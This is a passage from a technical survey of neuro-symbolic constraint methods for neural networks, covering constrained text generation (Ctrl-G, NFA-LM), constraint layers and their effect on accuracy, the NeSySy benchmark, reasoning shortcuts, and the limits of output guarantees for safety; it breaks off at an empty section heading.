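Ahmed and colleagues' *pseudo-semantic loss* trains a model to obey rules using only the neighbourhood of one text at a time, sampled from the model. For each position in the sample, it computes how probable every alternative token would be if all the other tokens stayed the same. It then treats the positions as independent and uses these probabilities in an ordinary constraint circuit.

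If the sample is "Cat sleeps", the program estimates the chance of ending in "barks" as 0.01, because it keeps "Cat" fixed when it scores the second word. The true value is 0.099. A sample that starts with "Dog" gives 0.9, so the estimate depends heavily on the sample. For each sample, the model must also score every text that differs from it by one token, which is about a million texts for 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

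| Task | Measure | Sequential model | With pseudo-semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, ten empty cells | valid and correct | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| Warcraft maps | valid path | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| Warcraft maps | exact match | 62.0% | 66.0% |

The loss only makes the constraint more likely to hold. After training, about one in five paths and seven in ten Sudoku boards still broke the rules. Ahmed and colleagues also used the loss to make the language model GPT-2 less likely to write words from a banned list.

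Ctrl-G, the system in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), leaves the language model unchanged and guides it with a simpler one, a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. The hidden Markov model moves through a sequence of hidden states, each of which depends only on the previous state and produces one token. A program can efficiently sum over all possible continuations of such a model, so it can compute the guide's estimate of the second factor exactly.

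Suppose the guide estimates that "barks" follows "Cat" 5% of the time and "Dog" 50% of the time. These estimates are far from the language model's 1% and 90%, but multiplying them by the language model's probabilities for "Cat" and "Dog" gives 0.045 and 0.05, so Ctrl-G starts with "Dog" 53% of the time. Masking would do so 10% of the time. If no allowed continuation exists after a token, the guide's estimate is exactly 0, so Ctrl-G never chooses that token. The output therefore always satisfies the constraint, and errors in the guide only affect which allowed text Ctrl-G generates. According to the paper, a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter guide outperformed the much larger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting and continuing text under logical rules.

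Ctrl-G needs the rule as a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine that reads the text token by token and is always in exactly one of a fixed number of states. Two states are enough for "the text contains the word cat". But for "Bob appears exactly 20 words after Alice", the machine has to track which of the last 20 words were "Alice", which takes about a million states. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several paths at once and needs only about 20 states, because each path only counts the words since one "Alice". But one text can then have several successful paths, so adding up the paths would count it more than once.

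Sun and Meel solved this problem in September 2026 with NFA-LM, which extends Ctrl-G to nondeterministic automata. The program randomly samples allowed continuations, working backwards from the end of the text, and assigns each one to a single path so that it counts once. The exact calculation is #P-complete, but this method gives estimates in polynomial time, within an error and a failure probability that the user sets in advance. At the last token, the program checks the rule exactly, so every text it completes satisfies the rule. The error bound covers the difference between the output and what the guide's exact probabilities would have produced, but not the difference between the guide and the language model, which could be larger.

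Resampling does not need a guide. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024), the language model writes a text freely, and the program builds a simple distribution around it, as in the pseudo-semantic loss. The program then draws candidate texts from that distribution, conditioned on the rule, so every candidate is guaranteed to satisfy it. "Cat sleeps" would usually become "Cat barks". Because the candidates tend to resemble the original samples, the program weights each one by its probability under the language model and draws the final text according to the weights. This favours "Dog barks", which is ten times as probable as "Cat barks" under the model. How closely the final texts follow the model's probabilities depends on the number and quality of the candidates.

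### Guarantees by type of constraint

| Constraint | Available guarantee | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of labels | Hard, at every threshold, by taking maxima | Small, even for thousands of labels |
| General propositional formula | Hard, with CCN+, a semantic probabilistic layer or a solver | Ranges from small to exponential, depending on the formula |
| Linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" | Hard for a corrected point (disjunctive refinement layer) or a whole distribution (probabilistic algebraic layer) | Compilation can produce too many inequalities; exact integration suits only a few dimensions |
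| Rules that depend on the input | Hard if the rules that apply are compatible and the optimiser returns a corner (DisjunctiveNet) | An optimisation for every prediction; exponential in the number of rules that apply |
| Word or format rules for text | Hard with masking, Ctrl-G, NFA-LM or resampling; none with pseudo-semantic loss | Small for masking; Ctrl-G depends on the size of the automaton, NFA-LM takes polynomial time, and resampling needs many candidates |

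## What do hard constraints cost in accuracy?

Enforcing a rule changes some of a network's predictions and can make them worse. But if the true labels always satisfy the rule, some measures of accuracy cannot get worse when the rule is added to a trained network.

Log loss is one of these measures. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true assignment. Adding a semantic probabilistic layer to a finished network subtracts the semantic loss, $-\ln Z$, from the log loss. Since $Z$ is at most 1, the semantic loss is never negative, so the log loss can't rise.

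The average improvement equals the network's average semantic loss on the test set, which limits what a constraint can add. A network that has learned the rule from its examples has a $Z$ close to 1 on most inputs, so removing the forbidden assignments changes almost nothing.

The argument applies to whole assignments, so the layer can still lower the probability of a correct single label. If a photograph shows a cat and the network gives 0.8 to "cat", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.4 to "animal", the layer lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.63.

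### Why exact matches survive

Ledaguenel and colleagues proved that picking the most probable allowed assignment never makes a correct answer wrong. The result extends to any repair that changes only predictions that violate the rule, since those predictions were already wrong.

Adding such a repair to a trained network therefore can't lower exact match, and can raise it by at most the share of predictions that broke the rule. Repair by a solver and CASPER both have this property.

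The maximum-based layer for hierarchies also keeps every correct prediction. Suppose the network gets every label right at a threshold of 0.5. If the photograph shows an animal, the network gives "animal" at least 0.5, and taking a maximum can't lower that. If it doesn't, it shows no cat or dog either, so all three scores are below 0.5, and so is their maximum. The same reasoning applies to CCN+, one label at a time. The layer moves a label across the threshold only if the labels before it and one of the compiled clauses require it. The true labels satisfy every compiled clause, because the clauses all follow from the original rules.

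### When each label counts separately

Enforcing the constraint can lower the Hamming score. If the network gives 0.55 to "cat", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.05 to "animal", thresholding gives "cat" alone, which the constraint forbids. The most probable allowed assignment is "nothing", and the maximum-based layer gives "cat and animal". The table shows how many of the three labels each answer gets right.

| What the photograph shows | "Cat" (forbidden) | "Nothing" | "Cat and animal" |
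|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| no animal | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| a horse | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a dog | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a cat and a dog | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the photograph shows a cat, the most probable allowed assignment lowers the Hamming score from 2/3 to 1/3. If it shows no animal, the maximum-based layer does the same. The exact-match score doesn't fall in either case, because the forbidden answer wasn't an exact match either.

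A repair that flips as few labels as possible can at most double the number of wrong labels. If the network got $d$ labels wrong, flipping those $d$ labels gives the true assignment, which the constraints allow. The repair therefore makes at most $d$ flips, leaving at most $2d$ labels wrong. The cat photograph reaches this limit, going from one wrong label to two.

Enforcing a constraint can lower the Hamming score, the share of labels predicted correctly, even when a model's probabilities are perfect. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that thresholding each label's own probability maximizes the expected score, whether or not the labels are independent. Suppose exactly one of three labels is true, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Thresholding at 0.5 predicts none of them, which violates the constraint, and gets (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 67% of the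 labels right on average. The best prediction that satisfies the constraint gets (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 60%.

Hierarchies don't have this problem, because accurate probabilities always satisfy them after thresholding. If a network outputs 0.55 for "cat" and 0.05 for "animal", at least one of those probabilities must be wrong.

*A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) points out that both measures are extreme and proposes a family of measures between them.

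### Exceptions, training and label order

If some true labels break the rule, the guarantee for exact match fails. For example, if 3% of the examples are exceptions, a network with a hard constraint gets all of them wrong, so its exact match can't exceed 97%. Annotation errors also lower the measured score. When an annotator marks "cat" and forgets "animal", the correct answer "cat and animal" counts as a mistake. With labels like these, enforcing the rule turns some forbidden wrong answers into right ones, but it also makes the network miss exceptions it had predicted correctly.

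Pal and Li's two experiments differ in how well the rules fit the data. In their artificial cooling task, the target values came from an optimiser that obeys the rules, with small random noise added. Their constraint layer had a lower prediction error than the plain network at every training size, especially on inputs from hotter and more humid conditions than in training. In the blood-cell task, the rules come from biological knowledge that Pal and Li describe as noisy and sometimes contradictory. A baseline that follows the rules and otherwise picks at random named the right cell type for only 17% to 19% of cells.

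On those cells, the layer's average F1 score across cell types was 0.11 higher than the plain network's with 23 training cells and 0.03 higher with 117. It was 0.06 lower with 234 cells, and the plain network was also ahead with 469. Each score is an average of only three runs, which often differed by more than these gaps, so the training-set size at which the layer loses its advantage is uncertain.

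Training with a constraint can also lose accuracy. The proof for exact match doesn't rule this out, because it compares two ways of reading predictions from the same weights, and a network trained through a layer has different weights, which may be better or worse. Earlier sections gave two cases: ordinary cross-entropy applied to the maximum-based layer can train the wrong label, and the projection in Konathala and colleagues' layer removes part of the gradient.

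Penalizing constraint violations during training can also reduce accuracy. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (2023) proves that such a penalty narrows the gap between training and test performance, but biases training toward a worse model if the model with the fewest errors isn't also the one with the fewest violations. In a hierarchy, for example, a network that answers "no" for every label never breaks a rule, however many errors it makes. The paper also shows that enforcing the constraint at prediction time can compensate for this bias.

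Training through a constraint layer can also help. Ledaguenel and colleagues trained image networks of many sizes on handwritten digits, on the 100 classes and 20 groups of CIFAR-100, and on 100 ImageNet classes with their parents (271 labels in all). They compared a plain network, semantic loss, a constraint layer used in both training and prediction, and the same constraint applied only at prediction. On all three tasks, the two methods that enforced the constraint at prediction had clearly more exact matches than the other two. Networks trained through the layer improved faster than those constrained only at prediction, but the gap shrank after the first passes through the data and was smaller for larger networks.

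The remaining source of accuracy loss is repairing predictions in a fixed label order, as CCN+ and CASPER do. This can't make a correct prediction wrong, but it can turn a forbidden prediction into an unlikely allowed one. The repair therefore misses some exact matches that a better repair would gain, and it may get more individual labels wrong.

### A test on generated tasks

Most comparisons so far come from people presenting their own constraint method. Buleshnyi and colleagues tested two methods they did not design, CCN+ and the disjunctive refinement layer, on artificial tasks from their generator, NeSySy. The unconstrained sequential model in their comparison is their own.

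NeSySy generates a random formula and then creates examples that satisfy it. In the yes/no tasks, each input is a list of ten numbers and each output has 15 labels. A generator network maps inputs to outputs, and a solver replaces any output that violates the formula with the nearest one that satisfies it. The methods under test must learn the resulting mapping from a dataset of 5,000 examples, 70% of which are for training.

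The main setting is the *clause-to-variable ratio*, the number of clauses divided by the number of labels. Each clause joins three randomly chosen labels, some of them negated, and so forbids one in eight of the 32,768 possible assignments. At a ratio of 2, the 30 clauses leave about 700 allowed assignments on average, and at a ratio of 4, the 60 clauses leave fewer than 30.

The tasks were hardest for a plain network at a ratio of about 2. With few clauses, the formula hardly alters the generator's outputs, and with many, so few outputs remain that guessing among them is easy. In 3,000 examples, the generator produced about 75 different outputs at ratio 2 and about 15 at ratio 4.

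Buleshnyi and colleagues compared the plain network with three alternatives. The first trains the network with a CCN+ layer. The second leaves training unchanged and repairs forbidden outputs with a solver. The third adds another network, which is not given the formula and predicts the labels in sequence from the original network's probabilities and the labels already predicted. At prediction time, it keeps the three most probable partial answers at each step.

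The table shows the change in exact match relative to the plain network, in percentage points. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how far an average might move if the experiment were repeated. By default, results are averages over 25 runs, five on each of five generated datasets. For this comparison, the researchers also tried three network sizes and reported the best one for each method and task.

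| Clauses per label | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model | Violations, plain network | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.02 ± 0.77 | +3.86 ± 0.53 | +7.48 ± 0.77 | 10.46% | 1.12% |
| 3 | +0.02 ± 1.07 | +2.90 ± 0.56 | +6.16 ± 1.40 | 8.68% | 0.44% |
| 4 | −1.58 ± 1.29 | +1.60 ± 0.62 | +3.14 ± 1.21 | 4.04% | 0.00% |

Solver repair improves accuracy much less than it would if it corrected every prediction that broke the rule. At ratio 2, the plain network broke the rule on 10.46% of examples, and repair raised exact match by 3.86 points. Repair therefore corrected roughly a third of these predictions and replaced the rest with answers that were allowed but wrong. The shares were similar at ratios 3 and 4.

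CCN+ also guarantees consistency, but its gains are close to zero, and at ratio 4 it appears to do 1.58 points worse than no constraint. That drop is only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could explain it. Adding CCN+ to a finished network can't reduce exact matches, so any real drop must come from training through the layer. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that correcting labels one at a time is to blame, in which case the harm comes from how those corrections change the training signal. The loss function may matter too. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz designed a special one for this kind of layer, but the settings in the NeSySy paper list ordinary cross-entropy for the plain network and don't name another loss for CCN+.

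The sequential model had no access to the rule, yet it gained about twice as much as solver repair. Unlike the plain network, it does not assume that the labels are independent, so it can learn which labels occur together. That may be easy here, because at ratio 2 only about 75 combinations appear in 3,000 examples. A model that reproduces combinations from its training data will seldom break the rule, even if it has learned nothing like the formula.

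### More data and numerical outputs

Buleshnyi and colleagues then fixed the ratio at 2 and varied the number of training examples, testing on the same 4,000 examples each time. The table again shows the change in exact match relative to the plain network.

| Training examples | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.82 | +5.29 | +8.36 |
| 400 | +0.02 | +6.14 | +9.40 |
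| 4,000 | −0.59 | +2.91 | +6.14 |
| 8,000 | −0.89 | +2.40 | +4.82 |
| 16,000 | −1.31 | +1.70 | +3.91 |

(A 70% share of their 20,000 examples would be 14,000, so the last row probably includes the examples set aside for tuning.)

Solver repair helps less as training data grows, as expected from the bound, because a better network breaks the rule less often. It also helped slightly less with 80 examples than with 400, probably because a network trained on very little data makes several mistakes at once, and the nearest allowed answer is then seldom the right one. For CCN+, only the drop in accuracy at 16,000 examples exceeds twice its standard error of 0.62, so it is the best evidence that training through the layer reduced accuracy.

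For numerical outputs, each label in the formula became a statement that an output lies in some interval. Compared with the plain network, solver repair reduced the average distance between predicted and true values by 2.6% at ratio 1 and by 5.0% at ratio 4. The disjunctive refinement layer increased this error by 38% at ratio 2, the highest ratio at which the layer could compile the rules.

That layer corrects the numbers in order, so an early correction can push later numbers far from the network's predictions. Even the nearest allowed value can be less accurate than the original prediction when the allowed region has a gap. For example, if a value must be at most 3 or at least 7, and the network predicts 4.5 when the true value is 7, the repair returns 3 and the error grows from 2.5 to 4.

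As the rules became stricter, the plain network's predictions got closer to the true values but further from the allowed region. A violation rate or a distance from the allowed region therefore can't be used to measure accuracy.

When Buleshnyi and colleagues split the inputs for the yes/no and numerical tasks into as many as five regions with a different formula in each, the plain network was less accurate and broke the rules more often. When rules vary by region, a network has to learn where each rule applies as well as what it forbids.

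### Do constraints improve accuracy?

In these experiments, constraints helped most when the network had little data or capacity and the rule excluded many answers but still left more than a handful. Ledaguenel and colleagues also found that, on images, the gains from constraints shrank as networks grew but levelled off above zero.

Buleshnyi and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog, a system that passes a network's label probabilities through a circuit to compute the probability that a formula is true. The training data showed whether the formula held but not the labels. DeepProbLog beat a plain network that directly predicted whether the formula held when the formula was moderately tight and the networks were small. With deeper networks, the plain one caught up.

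These gains may not be as large on real tasks. NeSySy's solver created the true labels by changing forbidden outputs to the nearest allowed ones. Solver repair corrects predictions in the same way, which probably favours it. In a real photograph, the right answer may not be the one that changes the fewest predicted labels. The generator can instead discard forbidden outputs, which makes the tasks easier. With the default generator, the plain network got 90.7% of examples exactly right when forbidden outputs were discarded and 70.8% when the solver repaired them. The comparison of methods used only repaired data, in which every example satisfied the rule, so it didn't test how the methods handle exceptions.

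The tasks are also small. With 15 labels, the training data can include most of the combinations a sequential model will need. The Warcraft maps have about $10^{10}$ valid paths. On these, the sequential model in Ahmed and colleagues' paper on pseudo-semantic loss matched 62.0% of the true paths, while the semantic probabilistic layer in their earlier paper matched 78.2%. Training details may differ between the papers, but the gap suggests that building in the constraint helps more when the training data can't cover the valid outputs.

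The other recent comparison on generated data leaves the same questions open. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) used rules from an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines classes and the relations allowed between them. For example, only artists can influence artists, so a record label can't. Each input describes two things, and the network has to classify both and name the relations between them. In the experiment, the ontology had ten classes and five relations.

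Lazzari and colleagues compared a plain network, semantic loss, a semantic probabilistic layer and DeepProbLog. They report that the classifiers that used semantic loss or the layer were more consistent than the plain network and at least competitive in accuracy. But they drew the examples from the same circuit that enforces the rules, so none of them break the rules. One of the colleagues, Vergari, also helped design the semantic probabilistic layer.

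Given NeSySy's results, any model claimed to gain accuracy from a constraint needs to be compared with the sequential model. Many earlier comparisons, including the 2022 tests of the semantic probabilistic layer, used a plain network with separate outputs as the baseline. Part of a gain over that baseline may come from modelling the dependence between labels, which doesn't require a constraint. Buleshnyi and colleagues did not test semantic loss or the semantic probabilistic layer, so their results don't show how much of either method's gain comes from the constraint itself.

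Buleshnyi and colleagues propose using a solver to repair the sequential model's output so that it always satisfies the rule, but they have not yet tested this. If the true labels satisfy the rule, the repair can't reduce exact matches. At ratio 2, it could increase them by at most 1.12 percentage points, the share of the model's predictions that broke the rule.

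## Does a consistent prediction mean the network learned the right concepts?

The rule "cats and dogs are animals" still holds if "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A network that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat therefore satisfies the rule on every photograph, so a constraint layer has nothing to correct. In most of the experiments so far, the training labels prevent this swap by fixing what each output means, since a network that answers "dog" for a photograph labeled "cat" gets a high loss. The constraint only removes contradictory predictions.

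Buleshnyi and colleagues contrast this setting with *distant supervision*, in which the training data show only the result of a rule. For example, a network might get pairs of handwritten digits with their sum but not the value of any digit, so it has to learn what a 3 looks like from the sums. Researchers call these hidden labels *concepts* and often train without them because they are expensive to collect. A network trained this way can get every result right and satisfy the rule even though its concepts mean the wrong things. Such a solution is a *reasoning shortcut*.

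### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light and can otherwise go. The training images are labeled with the right action, but not with the pedestrians or lights. Suppose the network learns to report a red light for a pedestrian and a pedestrian for a red light. The researchers then reuse these concepts in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

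| In the image | Network reports | Action, normal rule | Action, emergency rule | Right action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| red light | pedestrian | stop | stop | go |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | go | stop |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

Under the normal rule, the network that swaps red lights and pedestrians chooses the right action in all four situations, so neither more training images nor a test of its actions can reveal the swap. In an emergency, it stops at a red light on an empty road and drives on when there is a pedestrian ahead.

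A hard guarantee does not prevent this. The output "red light, no pedestrian, emergency, go" satisfies the emergency rule because the guarantee covers only the concepts the network reports, not what is on the road. The swap also makes explanations wrong, since the system would give a red light as its reason for stopping in front of a pedestrian.

### Counting shortcuts

Let $g$ be the true values of the concepts in an image and $\beta(g)$ the result that the rule gives for them. A map $\alpha$ describes what the network reports for each $g$. The intended map is $\alpha(g) = g$, and a shortcut is any other map that gives the right result for every $g$ in the training data. Marconato and colleagues count all the maps with right results, and subtracting the intended one leaves the number of shortcuts:

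$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\bigr] - 1$$

The formula assumes that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the result, and that the network reports a single answer with certainty.

If the training data contain every combination of concepts, and the network can report any combination for any image, then $M$ combinations that lead to the same result can be mapped to one another in $M^M$ ways. Multiplying these counts over all results gives the number of maps that always produce the correct result. In the driving rule, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are $1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$ maps. One reports the true concepts, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The rule "do these two binary digits differ?" has $2^2 \times 2^2 - 1 = 15$ shortcuts.

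By contrast, the rule $2c_1 + c_2$ for two yes/no concepts gives a different result for each of the four combinations, so it has no shortcuts. But each result is as informative as labels for both concepts, so someone who can collect these results hardly needs distant supervision.

The count covers only networks that are certain of their concepts. In their overview of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain why counting these is often enough. With probabilistic methods such as semantic loss, a network that splits its belief between two concept combinations with different results gives the right result a lower probability. The best-fitting networks can therefore only mix maps that each get every result right. If only the intended map does so, there are no mixed shortcuts either.

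Missing training data create more shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that writes the condition on $\alpha$ as a logical formula and counts the assignments that satisfy it, so a user can check a task for shortcuts before training. The paper applies the program to two rules about three yes/no concepts.

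| Rule | All 8 combinations in training | One example, rule true | One example, rule false |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three are true | 6 | 48 | 336 |
| an odd number are true | 24 | 192 | 192 |

These totals appear to include the intended map. Three concepts can be ordered in six ways, and reordering them never changes whether all three are true. For the odd-number rule, the network can also swap true and false for any two of the concepts, which gives four times as many maps.

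### When the rule fixes the meaning

Reading the parts of an input separately removes many shortcuts. If one network reads each digit on its own, it must make the same mistake everywhere, so it can't report "1, 3" for an image of "3, 1" while reading 3s and 1s correctly elsewhere. A theorem by Wang and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues present in their overview, gives a condition for such networks to avoid shortcuts. The rule must give different results for inputs that repeat different values, as addition does, since 3 + 3 is not 4 + 4.

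Under this condition, the concept error goes to zero as the error on results does, though slowly. With $k$ digits per example, the bound on the concept error is proportional to the $k$-th root of the error on results. Ignoring the constant, if the error on the sums of two digits is 1%, the bound still allows an error of about 10% on the digits.

The question "Do these two digits differ?" fails the condition because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give "no". Networks in the experiment by van Krieken and colleagues could therefore swap 0 and 1 without changing any answers. With three digits and the question "Is the number of 1s odd?", the swap changes the answer, so a network that reads the digits one at a time can't swap them and still answer correctly.

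In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested the effect of reading digits separately, using this three-digit rule and sums of two digits, with every combination in the training data. For each method, they trained networks until 30 fitted the results almost perfectly. When networks processed the whole input at once, all of them learned shortcuts on the three-digit rule, and 83% to 100% did on the sums, depending on the method. No network learned shortcuts on either task when it read the digits separately.

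Separate reading does not work for every rule. Suppose a network learns to recognise rock, paper and scissors from pairs of photographs labelled only with who won. If it reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, every outcome stays the same. Swapping only two gestures would change some outcomes, so a check for swaps would miss this shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives such a counterexample and a program that searches for all the alternative readings a rule allows. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) groups shortcuts that differ only by such a relabelling, so that tests can treat them as one failure.

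### Which layers are exposed

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the training data and the maps the network can learn, but not on the method that enforces the rule. All methods that apply the rule correctly to concepts that are certain therefore share the same shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues say their theory applies to methods including DeepProbLog, semantic loss and semantic probabilistic layers. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), DeepProbLog's reasoning layer affects the network during training exactly as semantic loss does, which is one reason these two share shortcuts. Protection against shortcuts therefore depends on which labels the training data contain, not on how strict the output guarantee is.

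| Method and training data | Exposed to shortcuts? |
|---|---|
| C-HMCNN, CCN or CCN+ with every label in the data | no |
| Semantic probabilistic layer or CASPER with the true path for every Warcraft map | no |
| Semantic loss with labels for only some photographs | only where the labelled photographs leave a label's meaning open |
| Solver repair of a finished network | keeps whatever meanings the network learned |
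| Any of these layers, DeepProbLog or MultiplexNet with only the rule or its result | yes, unless the rule and data exclude every other reading |

"No" in this table means that the true labels penalise a wrong reading. The network can still make ordinary mistakes.

### Right results with wrong concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench, a benchmark suite of tasks that provably allow shortcuts, and included the true concepts for testing. They trained five kinds of model, ten times each, on three of the tasks. In the first, a network learns to add two digits that are either both even or both odd. This leaves many shortcuts, because 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both make 12. In the second, it decides whether images of coloured shapes fit a common pattern. The third uses computer-generated traffic scenes, and they also tested it with the ambulance rule.

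The models include Logic Tensor Networks, which apply rules through fuzzy logic, and DeepProbLog. The concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and combines them using learned weights. In this comparison, it also received some concept labels. The other two, a plain network and one based on the pretrained image model CLIP, have no explicit concepts, so the researchers extracted concepts from them afterwards. The figures are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

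| Model | Sums: result | Sums: concepts | Shapes: result | Shapes: concepts | Traffic: result | Traffic: concepts | Ambulance: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
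| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog got most sums right while misreading nearly all the digits. Every model did worse under the ambulance rule, but the concept scores don't predict by how much. The concept bottleneck model had the best traffic concepts and the lowest ambulance score, while CLIP had the worst concepts and lost the least. This may be partly because the method for extracting concepts from CLIP and the plain network adds noise. The plain network also has no formula that a user could replace with the new rule, so its drop has causes besides misread concepts.

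In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on real dashcam images with 21 concepts and four actions. Its F1 score was 71.4% on actions but only 39.4% on concepts. Shortcuts don't explain all of the low concept score, since a network trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60.3%, and the annotations for some concepts were poor.

### What the remedies achieve

The same 2023 paper tested remedies on the even-and-odd sums with networks that read each digit separately. *Reconstruction* requires the network to redraw the image from its concepts plus a description of the handwriting style. The *entropy* penalty pushes the network to use all the digits equally often across many images, unlike the earlier entropy term, which makes individual predictions more confident. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

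| Remedy | DeepProbLog, sums | DeepProbLog, digits | Semantic loss, digits | Logic Tensor Networks, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| some concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| concept labels and entropy | 91.9 | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| all three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction needs no labels and reduces the number of possible shortcuts, but it did not help by itself. It rules out reading two different digits as the same one. The network can still swap two digits, because a swap loses no information and the image can still be redrawn. In the driving example, reconstruction would reduce the 26 shortcuts to five, including the swap of pedestrians and red lights.

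Concept labels are the most direct remedy for shortcuts. On the dashcam images, they raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 60.5%, about the same score as training on concept labels alone, but lowered its action score from 71.4% to 68.2%. In the worst case, excluding every shortcut requires labelled examples of every combination of concepts, and 21 yes/no concepts have about two million combinations. Foundation models could supply labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models get even basic concepts wrong.

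A version that needs fewer labels uses *prototypes*. A person labels a few images of each concept, and the network assigns each new image to the concept whose examples it most resembles. According to the overview, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) proved that this excludes as many shortcuts as full concept labels do if the concepts form separate clusters. The overview lists prototypes as preventing all shortcuts on benchmarks of digits and simple shapes, but not on the dashcam images. None of the ten remedies it compares has been shown to prevent all shortcuts on those images; four failed and six have no reported test.

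Training on several tasks that share concepts improved digit recognition in an experiment with three pairs of digits. Networks trained only on sums had a digit score of 0.0% with all three methods, and those trained only on products scored between 37.6% and 78.1%. Training on both gave scores between 98.3% and 99.8%. This approach requires labels for the second task, and it does not always ensure that the network learns the right concepts. For example, a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the correct sum, 9, and product, 20, for that pair. The overview is therefore wrong to claim that the sums and products of two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, allow only the correct reading.

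In the driving example, the second task could be the ambulance rule. If the training data give the right action under both rules for all four situations, only "pedestrian" and "pedestrian and red light" have the same pair of actions. This reduces the 26 shortcuts to three, all of which confuse these two combinations, so the network can no longer mistake a pedestrian alone for a red light alone.

People can also add rules about the concepts themselves. If no image may contain both a red and a green light for the car, the swapped network breaks the rule whenever a pedestrian appears at a green light. The method needs such images in the training data, and the overview lists no benchmark test of it. It also doesn't work for addition, where adding to the rule would change the task.

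In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) change the architecture instead, tying each network output to exactly one statement in the logic program. They report significantly fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods that use soft probabilities, but they tested only variants of the handwritten-digit task.

Where shortcuts remain, training several networks and averaging their outputs can at least show uncertainty about the concepts. Suppose half of the networks learned to swap pedestrians and red lights. For an image of a pedestrian, the average is split evenly between the two concepts, while all the networks still predict "stop". Under the ambulance rule, half of them would predict "go", so the disagreement gives a warning before anyone relies on the concepts. A single network with independent outputs can't represent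 an even split between "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light".

This approach requires training several networks, and agreement between them doesn't prove they are right, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. A single model can also learn to make uncertain predictions, as van Krieken and colleagues' joint model did when trained with the equal-probability loss. This uncertainty doesn't reveal which reading is correct, but it shows which concepts a person should label first.

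## Do output guarantees say anything about safe behaviour?

Some harms consist of breaking a known rule about outputs, and a hard guarantee prevents those. In the medicines example from Konathala and colleagues, if medicines A and B are dangerous together, the rule is ¬A ∨ ¬B, and a constraint layer makes it impossible for the software to recommend both. Suppose that, without the layer, the software recommends the pair to one patient in 100,000. Most tests would miss this, but it would affect about ten patients in a million. With the layer the number is zero, even for patients unlike any in the training data. A constraint layer can likewise prevent a robot's route from passing through a wall.

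People who design these layers often describe them as safety tools. *PiShield*, by Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, is meant to make a network's outputs meet safety requirements whatever the input. Ahmed and colleagues mention constraints that regulators impose. Giunchiglia compares the task with certification in the car and aircraft industries, where a manufacturer has to show an authority that its product meets high-level requirements. A guarantee that holds for any weights suits this process, because the manufacturer doesn't need a new proof each time it retrains the network.

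A rule on outputs prevents the harm only if the harm depends entirely on those outputs. If a patient already takes B on another doctor's prescription, recommending A alone satisfies the rule against recommending both but still produces the dangerous combination. The software could treat the patient's current medicines as fixed labels, but the protection would then depend on complete medical records.

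### Consistent before any training

The guarantee holds for any weights, so even an untrained network with a constraint layer is 100% consistent, and its consistency is not evidence that it has learned anything. In the driving dataset described next, the rules allow 4,985,868 sets of labels for each object. A program that picks one of these sets at random always satisfies the rules, but it picks the right set only about once in five million tries.

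### What 243 driving rules cover

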